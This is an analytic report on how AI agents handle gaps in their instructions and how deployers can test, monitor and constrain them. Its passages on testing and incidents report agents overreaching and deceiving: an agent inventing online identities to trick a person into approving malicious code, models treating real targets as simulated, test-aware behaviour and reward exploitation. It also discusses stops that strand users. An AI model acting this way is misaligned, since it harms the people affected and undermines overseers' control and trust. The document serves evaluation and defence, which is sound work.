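If every combination had the same 76.5% chance of success, all three runs would succeed about 45% of the time (0.765³), well below the actual 67.0%. For unclear instructions, the same calculation gives under 1%, while the actual figure was 9.8%. Successes were therefore clustered in certain combinations, which gives some support to step 3 of the argument, that defaults are stable enough to predict. A deployer has to repeat the same tasks to find out which ones an agent handles consistently.

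The best model also depends on the measure.

| Model | Complete: all three runs | Unclear: average | Unclear: at least one | Unclear: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.8% | 17.0% | 23.9% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 76.0% | 13.6% | 21.0% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.3% | 24.8% | 39.9% | 11.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 55.7% | 23.7% | 36.1% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.1% | 19.5% | 32.4% | 8.5% |

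GLM-5.3 came fourth in consistency with complete instructions and first with unclear ones, though its lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash is only 1.3 points and could be chance. On unclear instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average was nearly eight points higher than GPT-5.6-Sol's, but it succeeded in all three runs only slightly more often, so much of its advantage came from tasks it completed in only some runs. Codex had the highest average of any harness, at 22.2% compared with 19.9% for NullClaw, but agents in NullClaw succeeded in all three runs more often.

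### How gaps change overall success

A real workload mixes tasks with and without gaps. Let *u* be the share of tasks that have a gap, *S*₀ the success rate on tasks without one, and *S*₁ the success rate on tasks with one. Out of *N* tasks, the agent succeeds on about (1 − *u*)*N* × *S*₀ of those without a gap and *uN* × *S*₁ of those with one. Dividing the total by *N* gives overall success:

*S* = (1 − *u*)*S*₀ + *uS*₁

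If one task in five has gaps, the formula gives 0.8 × 76.5% + 0.2 × 19.7% ≈ 65% with the averages from *AM-Bench*. A test that used only complete instructions would overstate success, as step 6 predicts, by about 11 points. The formula also works for success in all three runs and for the share of runs that break a limit.

| Tasks with a gap | Average success | Success in all three runs | Runs that break a limit |
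|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 67.0% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 73.7% | 64.1% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 70.8% | 61.3% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 65.1% | 55.6% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 48.1% | 38.4% | 15.5% |

The last column changes most in relative terms. When one task in five has gaps in its instructions, average success falls by about a seventh, but agents break limits more than five times as often.

These figures assume that the six kinds of gap are equally common, which is unlikely in any real office. If every gap were a missing limit, overall success at a 20% share would be 61%, and if every gap were an ambiguous limit, it would be 68%. The scoring of the missing-limit versions is also the most open to dispute. Leaving them out barely affects success (66%) but lowers the share of runs that break a limit from 7.0% to 4.4%.

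The calculation also assumes that nobody answers the agent's questions. Using the researchers' estimates of what answers would add, overall success rises only to about 67%, because the agents seldom asked. Finally, the calculation assumes that tasks with gaps are otherwise as hard as the rest. Managers may write carelessly mainly when a job is routine, and the agent would then do better than calculated.

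Nobody knows *u* for offices in general, but a deployer can estimate it by reading a random sample of past requests. If 20 out of 100 have a gap, the true share is probably between 13% and 29%, which would mean an overall success rate of about 60% to 69%, based on the *AM-Bench* figures. The people reading the requests need to know the work well, because an outsider can't tell whether staff already know what a word like "everyone" means in a request.

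### A test programme for deployers

Deployers have to measure the other two numbers in the formula by testing their own agent. A sensible test programme starts with real tasks that the agent handles well when given complete instructions, then adds one difficulty at a time.

| Test | With the supplier agent | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one piece of information | Leave out who "everyone" is, then restore that and leave out the ban on outside contact | A guess, a question or a stop, and any broken limit |
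| Leave the agent idle | Let it finish the list, then keep calling it every half hour for four days | Any action, especially a repeated one, and the cost |
| Inject a fault | Reject the email, lock the spreadsheet or disable the command that ends the run | Retries, workarounds and invented results |
| Withhold replies | Answer its questions at once, after three hours or never | Whether it waits, asks again or goes ahead |

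Deleting a sentence from the instructions may not remove the information, because the agent may find the same fact elsewhere. To check for this, Huang and colleagues compared the request with the tools' names, descriptions, results and error messages. They also kept their notes on each change outside the agent's workspace. A deployer should do both. Some of their versions with a missing limit also encouraged the agent to use doubtful material, which a deployer should avoid. Once the effects of single gaps are clear, it makes sense to test combinations, because a hurried manager may leave out several things at once.

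The idle test should run for much longer than Szeider's ten cycles. Over four days of half-hourly calls (192 in all), a behaviour that occurs in 2% of calls has about a 98% chance of appearing at least once, if the calls are independent. The test should also be long enough to trigger compaction and show whether the agent acts on its own notes from the day before.

Some of the apparent faults in a test should be rules, such as a cap of 100 recipients, since an agent may treat both faults and rules as obstacles. Another useful test is to let an email go out but hide the confirmation, to see whether the agent sends it again.

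Deployers need to test the exact model and harness they plan to use. In *AM-Bench*, switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success on unclear instructions by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's by 8.1. NanoBot had the lowest average of the four harnesses, yet the best of the 20 model-harness pairings was GLM-5.3 in NanoBot. For the same reason, deployers should repeat the tests after every update to the model, harness, system prompt or tools. A smaller set of tests can cover minor updates if it includes the defaults that would do the most harm.

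These tests should run in a closed copy of the office's systems, because testing can cause incidents. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave them internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, describes one agent that wrote malicious code and invented online identities to trick a person into approving it. Stanciuc writes that no real-world harm resulted and that AISI no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

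### What to record besides completion

One *AM-Bench* task shows why measuring reliability requires checking an agent's actions as well as its output. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a report on a website's access logs twelve times, across two harnesses, with either complete instructions or ambiguous limits. The twelve reports were byte-for-byte identical, but the agent broke a limit in five of the runs. In one, it opened a security file containing secret material.

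The deployer needs a log of every action, including those that the software blocked. A blocked attempt does no damage, but it shows what the agent would have done with wider permissions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording these attempts along with rule compliance, recurring failures, the severity of each error, whether the agent recovered and how long it took to return to a safe state. It also recommends that testers report how complete each run's record is, because gaps in the record can be mistaken for an absence of errors.

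For instruction gaps, the record should also include whether the agent asked a question, whether it asked about the right thing, and what it had already done by then. For example, if the agent has already emailed 260 companies, it is too late to ask who "everyone" includes.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides consistency into three parts: whether an agent's repeated runs reach the same outcome, take similar paths, and use similar amounts of time and money. Similar paths make an agent easier to audit. A sudden change in cost can also be a useful warning, since agents in *AM-Bench* used far more text when the context was unclear.

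The financial-services paper advises testers to keep these measures separate and to set minimum results before the runs begin. A single combined score would let fast work offset leaked files. If the minimums are set afterwards, a 3% rate of emailing the wrong people can seem acceptable to someone who has already promised a launch date.

### Rare defaults

Even a good test programme can miss rare behaviour. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an agent with no successes in a set of runs may still have some chance of success, and the same is true of harmful actions. If an agent does no harm in *n* independent runs, its true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level.

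Suppose a deployer runs 20 tasks 15 times each and sees no harm in any of the 300 runs. The average rate of harm across those tasks is probably below 1%, but at 1%, an agent that handles 2,000 such tasks a month could still do harm about 20 times. For any one task, with only 15 runs, the rate could be as high as 18%. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand, the deployer would need about 3,000 runs without harm, and would have to start again after an update that changed the agent's behaviour.

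Few deployers have the resources to run every task many times. It is more practical to concentrate the runs on irreversible actions, and to make taking them as tempting as it could plausibly be in real work. The results then show what the agent can be induced to do, but they don't estimate how often it will do so in ordinary use.

### Test awareness

A model may also suspect it is being tested and act differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

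A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less if it behaves the same way regardless. Anthropic tried to measure this with tools that read a model's internal states. A judge model then scored each test transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had shaped a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little indication of how the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the test results make the model look better or worse than it is.

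Hsu and Arnesen found that models behaved worse in OpenAI's evaluations than in comparable real situations. A model may also take risks because it thinks the situation isn't real. After the incident in AISI's test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

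Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model believed it was in a simulation. That seems right, since a model in deployment could mistake real people for simulated ones and behave just as badly. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is harder to interpret. Deployers can reduce the problem by building tests from copies of their own past work, including its untidy file names and half-finished email threads, and by comparing the results with logs from actual use.

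Developers with much larger testing budgets have not solved this either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines the claim that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim is correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Catastrophic misalignment is also much more serious than a wrongly addressed email. Still, if the developer's methods might miss it, a deployer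 should not treat a few hundred clean runs as strong evidence of reliability.

### Incident collections and log searches

Evidence from real use avoids some of these problems, but it rarely gives an incident rate. Calculating one requires a clear definition of an incident, a count of every event that meets the definition, and the number of tasks in which an incident could have occurred.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and was deceptive. No agent managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

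The collection is useful for learning what can go wrong, but the number 44 depends heavily on how METR gathered the cases. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating in its own evaluations and picked the 18 most interesting. Another 24 cases came from public documents, and 21 of those were from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that a developer publishes about a new model. A company that publishes more details will supply more cases, so this doesn't mean Anthropic's agents are worse than others. Only two cases came from companies that shared them anonymously. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report. The collection covers deliberate acts, so it would leave out many unanticipated defaults in which the agent guessed wrong.

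A developer can search its own logs, where it at least knows the total number of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which the company began after a narrower search had missed an incident. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

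Dividing the four cases by the 481 million transcripts would give a tiny number with very little meaning. The transcripts included training runs and subagent logs, and in many of these the model probably had no opportunity to reach an outside system. The scan also covered only one kind of event, so it would have missed an agent that deleted the wrong rows in a local spreadsheet.

### Business surveys

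Surveys give much higher numbers. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) covers a Harris Poll survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries. The survey found that 53% of those in the UK, and 31% overall, had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers. Dataiku, which sells AI software to businesses, commissioned the survey.

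*88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident" in the last year* (Kelly, 2026) reports its headline figure alongside a warning from ServiceNow, a business software company, that more incidents will come. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a survey by the research firm EMA. Companies that sell tools for controlling agents benefit when customers worry about agents, which is a reason to treat the survey answers with caution but doesn't make them false.

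The two UK figures appeared within a month of each other and differ by 35 points. The difference may come mostly from the questions, because a "security incident" could include a blocked attempt that never affected a customer. Also, respondents can report only what they noticed, so a company with better monitoring may report more incidents.

Even with perfect answers, a share of companies is not a rate per task. If a company gives its agents *N* tasks and each has an independent probability *r* of an incident, the chance of at least one incident is

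1 − (1 − *r*)*ᴺ*

This equals 53% when *r* is about one in 1,300 if the company runs 1,000 tasks, and about one in 1.3 million if it runs a million. The same survey result could therefore come from agents that differ a thousandfold in reliability. As companies give agents more work, the share of companies with at least one incident will tend to rise even if the agents get somewhat better.

A deployer can get closer to a real rate by counting its agent's tasks and having someone check a random sample of them in full. If 6 of 300 sampled runs broke a limit, the rate is about 2%, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 4%. The checker should look at what the agent changed as well as its written reasoning, because AISI warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A random sample will miss most rare events, but it can reveal kinds of departure nobody had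 thought to search for.

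## How organisations can choose defaults and make them hold

A deployer can test its agent and check samples of its work to learn roughly what it does when instructions are ambiguous or missing. The deployer can then decide what the agent should do instead, and much of that decision is about when the agent should ask and when it should act.

### The ask-or-act rule

Asking pays when the expected cost of a wrong guess is greater than the cost of the question and the wait. Let *e* be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it acts on a wrong guess, *K* the cost of interrupting the user and *W* the cost of waiting for a reply. The agent should ask when

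*eL* > *K* + *W*

To put invented figures on the supplier email example, suppose there is a 30% chance that the manager meant the purchasing team, and that sending an internal list to 260 outside companies would cost $2,000 in apologies and awkward phone calls. The expected cost of guessing is $600. If the question takes a minute of the manager's time ($1) and delays the email by an hour ($10), asking costs $11, so the agent should ask. It would have to be about 99.5% sure of its reading before guessing made sense.

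The agent should pick a name for the new file and mention it. Even if there is a 40% chance that the manager wants the date in the name, renaming the file takes perhaps 50 cents' worth of time, so guessing costs 20 cents on average. Asking costs $1 for the interruption alone.

The rule assumes that every question gets a useful answer. If only a share *a* of them do, the left side becomes *aeL*. In the experiments by Pu and colleagues, the agent asked about the wrong part of the task in 41% of the runs where it asked questions. With *a* at 59%, asking about the supplier email is still clearly worthwhile ($354 against $11), but in a closer case it might not be.

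Reversible actions need one more step. Suppose the user notices a wrong guess in time with probability *r*, and undoing it costs *U*. The loss from a wrong guess is then, on average,

*rU* + (1 − *r*)*L*

Deleting the sixty dormant suppliers is reversible if the spreadsheet keeps old versions. Suppose restoring them costs $2, an unnoticed deletion eventually costs $600, and the agent again has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the manager would notice 95% of the time, a wrong guess costs about $32 on average. Guessing therefore has an expected cost of just under $10, and the agent may as well go ahead. If the manager would notice only half the time, the expected cost rises to about $90 and the agent should ask. Being able to undo an action is worth little if nobody is likely to notice the mistake. The agent could also move the sixty rows to a second sheet, where a mistake would do little harm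 even if it went unnoticed for months. Changing the action like this is often better than either asking or guessing.

When the user is away, *W* goes up. If the manager is on a plane until tomorrow and the delay costs $100, the agent should still ask about the email, but it should no longer ask when a guess has an expected cost of $50. *W* should include only the cost of delaying the steps that depend on the answer, since the agent can merge the duplicates and draft the email in the meantime. A deployer can also reduce *W* by naming a second person who may answer. If nobody replies, the agent should not treat that as permission.

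The rule's weak point is that someone has to estimate *e* and *L*. Agents are poor at judging *L*, given how little the coding agents in UnderSpecBench reacted to wording that implied greater possible damage. The deployer should therefore sort actions by possible harm beforehand. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) argues for sorting them mainly by reversibility, because it determines whether a failure can be remedied.

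They also doubt that anyone can measure *e* well. A deployer can check afterwards whether an action exceeded a budget, but it can't observe what the user had in mind, and users who accept the result may just be putting up with it. That is a good reason to distrust precise confidence scores, though the supplier email shows that a rough estimate is often enough.

### What developers have written

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), OpenAI suggested that agents should by default favour the least disruptive action that still achieves their goal. For the supplier agent, that would probably mean emailing only the purchasing team.

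The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) warned of an agent that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes the files. It told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

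OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026, and *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions. When a request is ambiguous, a model should now cover all the likely readings if it can, and otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative as needed. Covering every likely reading works well for a written answer but badly for many actions. For example, the supplier agent would still do the damage if it covered both readings by sending the list to the purchasing team and the suppliers.

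OpenAI also moved the rule about controlling and communicating side effects from the "root" level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to the "user" level, where users can override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although it made no practical difference according to the Claude model he consulted. A deployer that wants this rule to hold should probably write its own version. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. A deployer that builds its own application can therefore set limits that its users can't lift.

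Under one new root-level rule, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation. The rule addresses the security incidents, in which models repeatedly used a task's resemblance to a simulation as an excuse for their actions.

Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave and why, relies more on character and judgement than on rules, but it gives direct guidance on when to wait and when to finish. Anthropic accepts that waiting for a person can hold up work considerably, and wants Claude to look for ways to limit this, such as asking while it carries on with other work or making its choices easy to reverse. Anthropic considers a pause most worthwhile just before a destructive action. If nobody seems to know that a process is still running, or activity continues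 around a settled matter, as when the two shop agents congratulated each other all night, Claude should bring the work to an orderly close or get someone's attention.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which should guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft puts human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under the draft, the supplier agent would have to leave the email unsent once it hit the cap on recipients. The code covers only Microsoft's in-house models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*), so it would not apply to an agent that runs on another company's model.

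These documents describe the behaviour developers are aiming for. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's warning that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training at the time of publication. A deployer can reasonably use these documents as a list of behaviours to test for, but shouldn't assume that its agent already has those behaviours.

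### Training models to ask

Developers can change a default during training by rewarding the model for good questions. The model has to learn both when to ask and what to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes CIGAsk, a method that rewards the two separately and trains small models to answer questions about documents and tables. In one example, a user asks for an operating loss figure, but the table has one for 2018 and another for 2019.

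To reward what the model asks, the researchers use a copy of the model that stays fixed during training. They measure how much the user's reply raises the probability that this copy gives to the correct answer:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

If the reply "2019" raises the probability from 40% to 80%, the gain is log 2, or about 0.69. The gain is almost zero when a vague question gets a vague reply.

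The model gets a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query. It loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous query or asks about a clear one, and gets no bonus or penalty for answering a clear query directly. If the model estimates that a query is ambiguous with probability *q*, asking earns 0.3*q* − 0.3(1 − *q*) on average and answering earns −0.3*q*. Leaving aside the other rewards, asking is therefore better when *q* is above one third.

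That threshold is the same whether a wrong answer would waste a minute or wipe out a week of bookings. For agents that take actions, a developer would want larger penalties for more harmful mistakes.

The table shows results for the version with 7 billion parameters on a set of financial questions. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the final answers match the correct ones.

| Method | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
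|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Prompted to ask first every time | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Prompted to choose | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

When a prompt let the model decide whether to ask a clarifying question, it asked more often about the clear queries than the ambiguous ones. Fine-tuning it on example conversations that included clarifying questions didn't get it to ask any. These results are fairly strong evidence that a small model needs more than a prompt or a few demonstrations to learn when to ask.

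About 61% of the questions CIGAsk produces would still be unnecessary. Only about 16% of the queries in this set are ambiguous, so of every 1,000 queries, the model would ask about roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones. An office whose requests are mostly clear would have the same problem. The user in the test was also a language model that knew the right interpretation, and nothing in the test was irreversible.

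Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, applied a similar reward to tool-using agents in simulated retail and airline customer service. After each tool call, a separate model, the clarifier, checks the result and either asks the customer a question or decides that none is needed. The reward measures how much the exchange raises the probability of the customer's true goal.

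The method raised success by 3.7% on average across five agents and added 0.3 steps. In a more detailed comparison with a very small clarifier, success was 15.4% without questions, 14.9% with an untrained clarifier and 17.8% with the trained one. The untrained clarifier intervened 4.2 times per task and the trained one 1.3 times, so fewer, better questions helped more. But the airline test had only 50 tasks, so the gain of three percentage points there amounts to one or two tasks.

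When training instead rewarded questions that another language model judged to be good, average success fell to 13.2%, and success on the airline tasks fell from 14.3% to 8.0%. A question can sound good without producing any useful information. Anthropic had a similar problem with a reward meant to encourage honesty, which its model exploited by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

For agents like the supplier agent, a drawback is that the clarifier acts after a tool call. That is fine if the call was a failed search, but too late if the call sent 260 emails.

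Developers can also remove some of the training that produces bad defaults. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating. It put the flagged environments back only after fixing them. Most deployers can't change a model's training, so they depend more on the software around the model.

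### Giving the agent a way to ask, stop and wait

A model that has learned to ask questions still needs a harness that delivers them. At a minimum, the harness should offer three actions. "Ask" sends a question, pauses the steps that depend on the answer and lets the rest continue. "Stop" ends the run and records the reason. "Idle" ends the current call and specifies what should restart the agent, such as a new message from the manager. The deployer should test that each action works, because the security test with the broken exit showed that this can't be assumed.

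People also need a way to stop the agent. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) advises companies to find out how quickly they can stop an agent if something goes wrong. Speed matters because an agent can make a mistake worse "by taking additional actions based on that first mistake", says Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in the article. A stop command that took effect only after the current job finished would not have helped Summer Yue.

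The harness can also interrupt the agent automatically. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asks outside testers to give their monitoring software the scope of the exercise, since the software can't spot a departure from limits it hasn't been given.

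It also recommends confirming before a test that the task is possible, because agents that can't finish a task tend to look for other routes. The same check is useful in an office. Whoever set up the supplier agent could have compared the 260 addresses with the mail system's cap of 100 and found the conflict before the agent did.

### Limiting and tracing actions

Bhatia and Neuman regard it as settled that a model should not authorise its own actions. They distinguish between checking whether an action follows the rules and checking whether it does what the user wanted. Ordinary software can give a definite yes or no on the first, but any check of the second produces only an estimate.

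Permissions belong to the first kind. If the supplier agent's account can email only staff, the agent can't email suppliers, however it interprets "everyone". Verifiable Intent, a standard for agent purchases that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026, applies the same principle by using cryptography to tie a purchase to a person's authorisation for a certain amount, merchant and period. It also carries the user's open-ended instructions but doesn't enforce them, which is why Bhatia and Neuman worry that the name overstates what the standard does.

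Official work in this area has so far concentrated on identity and access. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, through its cybersecurity centre, has proposed a demonstration project that applies identity standards to agents, including how to identify an agent, delegate authority to it, authorise its actions and log them. This would help a deployer whose agent now borrows an employee's login, because an agent with its own identity can have narrower access and leave a clearer record. But the project concerns who may do what, so the deployer still has to decide when the agent should ask.

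*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) suggests judging what the user wanted by looking at where each part of an action came from. Before a tool call runs, the paper's program, ProvenanceGuard, compares it with the user's request, the tools' documentation and the record of earlier actions. It blocks the call if it fails any of three checks.

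- **Tool.** A user asks the agent to "request $30" from someone, and the agent chooses the tool that sends money. Nothing in the request supports that choice.
- **Details.** The agent chooses the right tool but fills in an amount or a recipient that it can't trace to anything in the context.
- **Interpretation.** A user asks the agent to "handle" a payment request, and it pays. Rejecting the request or showing it to the user would have fitted the wording equally well.

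The supplier agent's email would pass the first check, because the manager asked it to send something, and the second, because the addresses come from the spreadsheet. It would fail the third, because "everyone" has two plausible readings, and the program would then ask the manager.

The researchers tested ProvenanceGuard with 11 language models on two benchmarks and compared it with simply asking a model to judge each action. On recorded runs that contained a misaligned action, ProvenanceGuard reduced the error rate from 44.3% to 2.1% on one benchmark and from 32.4% to 18.7% on the other, which simulates office work. On the office benchmark, it also interrupted fewer successful runs (13.0% compared with 31.2%). Improving both is impressive because stricter checks usually cause more interruptions. Still, at these rates, about one in eight successful office tasks would be interrupted, and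 ProvenanceGuard would get nearly a fifth of the misaligned office runs wrong.

A provenance check is reliable only if the evidence it accepts is reliable. If the supplier agent has saved one of its own guesses as a note, the check could trace a deletion to that note and allow it. A deployer that includes the agent's memory in the check should treat only what a person wrote as an instruction. The check should also use the original request rather than a summary from compaction, because the summary may have left out a limit.

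### Approval by people

A person's approval is usually the last safeguard before a risky action, and its strength depends on what share of harmful requests people reject. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of permission prompts, but that number alone doesn't show that users are careless. If 95% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would accept 95% of them. A deployer can measure how well people catch harmful requests by adding known bad ones to a copy of its system and counting how many get through.

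Frequent confirmation requests will probably protect users less than they appear to, because users learn to approve them without reading. Bhatia and Neuman point to research on security warnings, which people often stop heeding when they see too many. Anthropic found that even its own specialist reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use for longer.

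A reviewer who sees fewer requests can therefore stop more harm. As a made-up example, suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day, two of them harmful, and a reviewer who sees all 100 catches 30% of the harmful ones. Over 100 days, the reviewer stops 60 of the 200 harmful requests. Now suppose the harness forwards only the ten riskiest requests each day, these include 80% of the harmful ones, and the reviewer, with more time for each, catches 90% of those. The reviewer then stops 144. The result depends on how well the harness picks out the risky requests, but the example shows why a deployer shouldn't judge a system by how often it asks for approval.

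The wording of a prompt probably matters as well. A manager can judge the risk more easily from "send the supplier list to 260 outside addresses, which can't be undone" than from "run the mail command".

### The case against caution

Some of these measures would be unnecessary if people wrote better instructions. The evidence for this is strong, since the agents that Huang and colleagues tested nearly always kept to stated limits. Writing a rule down is also cheaper than answering the same question every week. If writing a clear rule costs $20 and answering each question costs $11, the rule saves money once it has prevented two questions. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to state in every prompt which targets and actions are in scope, and an office could do the same with a short template for recurring jobs.

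But people can write rules only for the gaps they have thought of, and Anthropic hadn't thought of the police tip form. Instructions and cautious defaults work best together, because the agent's questions show the deployer what the instructions leave out. The deployer can then add it so that the agent doesn't have to ask again.

Others would object that users pay for initiative. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models to show "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". A supplier agent that asked permission to make a backup copy would be irritating.

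Under the ask-or-act rule, the agent can still take initiative wherever a wrong guess would do little harm, which covers most of the steps in an ordinary task. Where a wrong guess could do more harm, the agent can show initiative by preparing the work. For example, a finished draft with the recipients left blank saves the manager nearly as much time as a sent email. The Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants.

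Frequent questions are a more serious problem, because each one makes the next less worthwhile. By the tenth question of the morning, an interruption disrupts the manager's work more (*K* goes up) and the manager answers less carefully (*a* goes down). Combining questions helps, since three in one message are little more disruptive than one. Asking early, before the manager goes into a meeting, also helps. Even so, an agent that asks about everything leaves the manager doing much of the thinking they meant to hand over.

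Designers most easily overlook the objection that stopping can also do harm. Bhatia and Neuman imagine a user who sends an agent to rent an apartment. The agent pays a holding deposit, which the user loses if the application falls through. The letting agency's own agent then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects that this is more than the user agreed to share and ends the process. This protects the user's data, but the user loses the deposit and the apartment and receives only an error message. A person could have negotiated, complained or decided to hand over the documents.

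Bhatia and Neuman propose attaching a recovery step to each permission. For example, permission to pay a deposit would come with an action to take if the process fails. Database designers have long used a similar pattern, in which each step of a long transaction has a matching step that compensates for it. Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge that if recovery becomes easy and dependable, developers may take less care to understand the user's intent.

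The rental case is hypothetical, and nobody knows how often safe stops leave users worse off. A recovery step also can't get a deposit back unless the agency agrees to return it. Still, the example shows a gap in the simple ask-or-act rule, which leaves out the harm that not acting can do. Once the agent has paid the deposit, stopping also hurts the user, and the harm grows as the deadline approaches. It is better to ask before the first irreversible step. The agent could have asked the agency which documents it would want and shown the user the list before paying.

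When an agent has to stop halfway, it should tell the user what it has done, what they will lose if nothing happens, how long they have to act and what they could do. With that information, the user of the rental agent could at least have made the decision themselves.

### Defaults for one deployment

Someone has to be responsible for each default, or nobody will notice when it stops working. Developers and deployers increasingly divide this responsibility in writing. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes new chapters in the company's internal standard that separate developers' duties from deployers'. The deploying organisation should give its share of the responsibility to named people who can change the relevant setting. The table shows how this might look for the supplier agent.

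| Situation | Default | What makes it hold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle time: the list is finished | Report once, then stay idle until the manager writes | The harness accepts "nothing to do" and cancels the remaining calls | Engineer who runs the harness |
| Ambiguity: the readings differ in who gets an email or what the agent deletes | Ask one combined question and carry on with the rest | A tool for questions, and a provenance check on emails and deletions | Purchasing manager |
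| Ambiguity: the readings differ only in layout or file names | Choose one and say so at the top of the report | System prompt | Purchasing manager |
| No reply by the end of the day | Leave the step undone and ask the deputy | A second contact in the harness | Purchasing manager |
| Unstated limit: contact with outsiders | Don't write to anyone outside the company without approval | The account can email only staff until the manager approves a list of recipients | Head of IT security |
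| Unstated limit: removing data | Move rows to an archive sheet and keep them for 90 days | The agent has no tool for permanent deletion | Owner of the supplier data |
| Error: a temporary fault | Check whether the first attempt worked, then retry at most twice | The harness counts the attempts | Engineer who runs the harness |
| Error: a refusal or a cap | Treat it as a rule, keep the draft and report | The harness counts recipients across batches | Mail administrator |

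Some of these choices are debatable. Ninety days is a guess at how long it takes a buyer to notice that a supplier is missing. A company that writes to its suppliers every day would find the approval step tiresome, so it could allow outside emails that use a standard template and keep the approval step for everything else.

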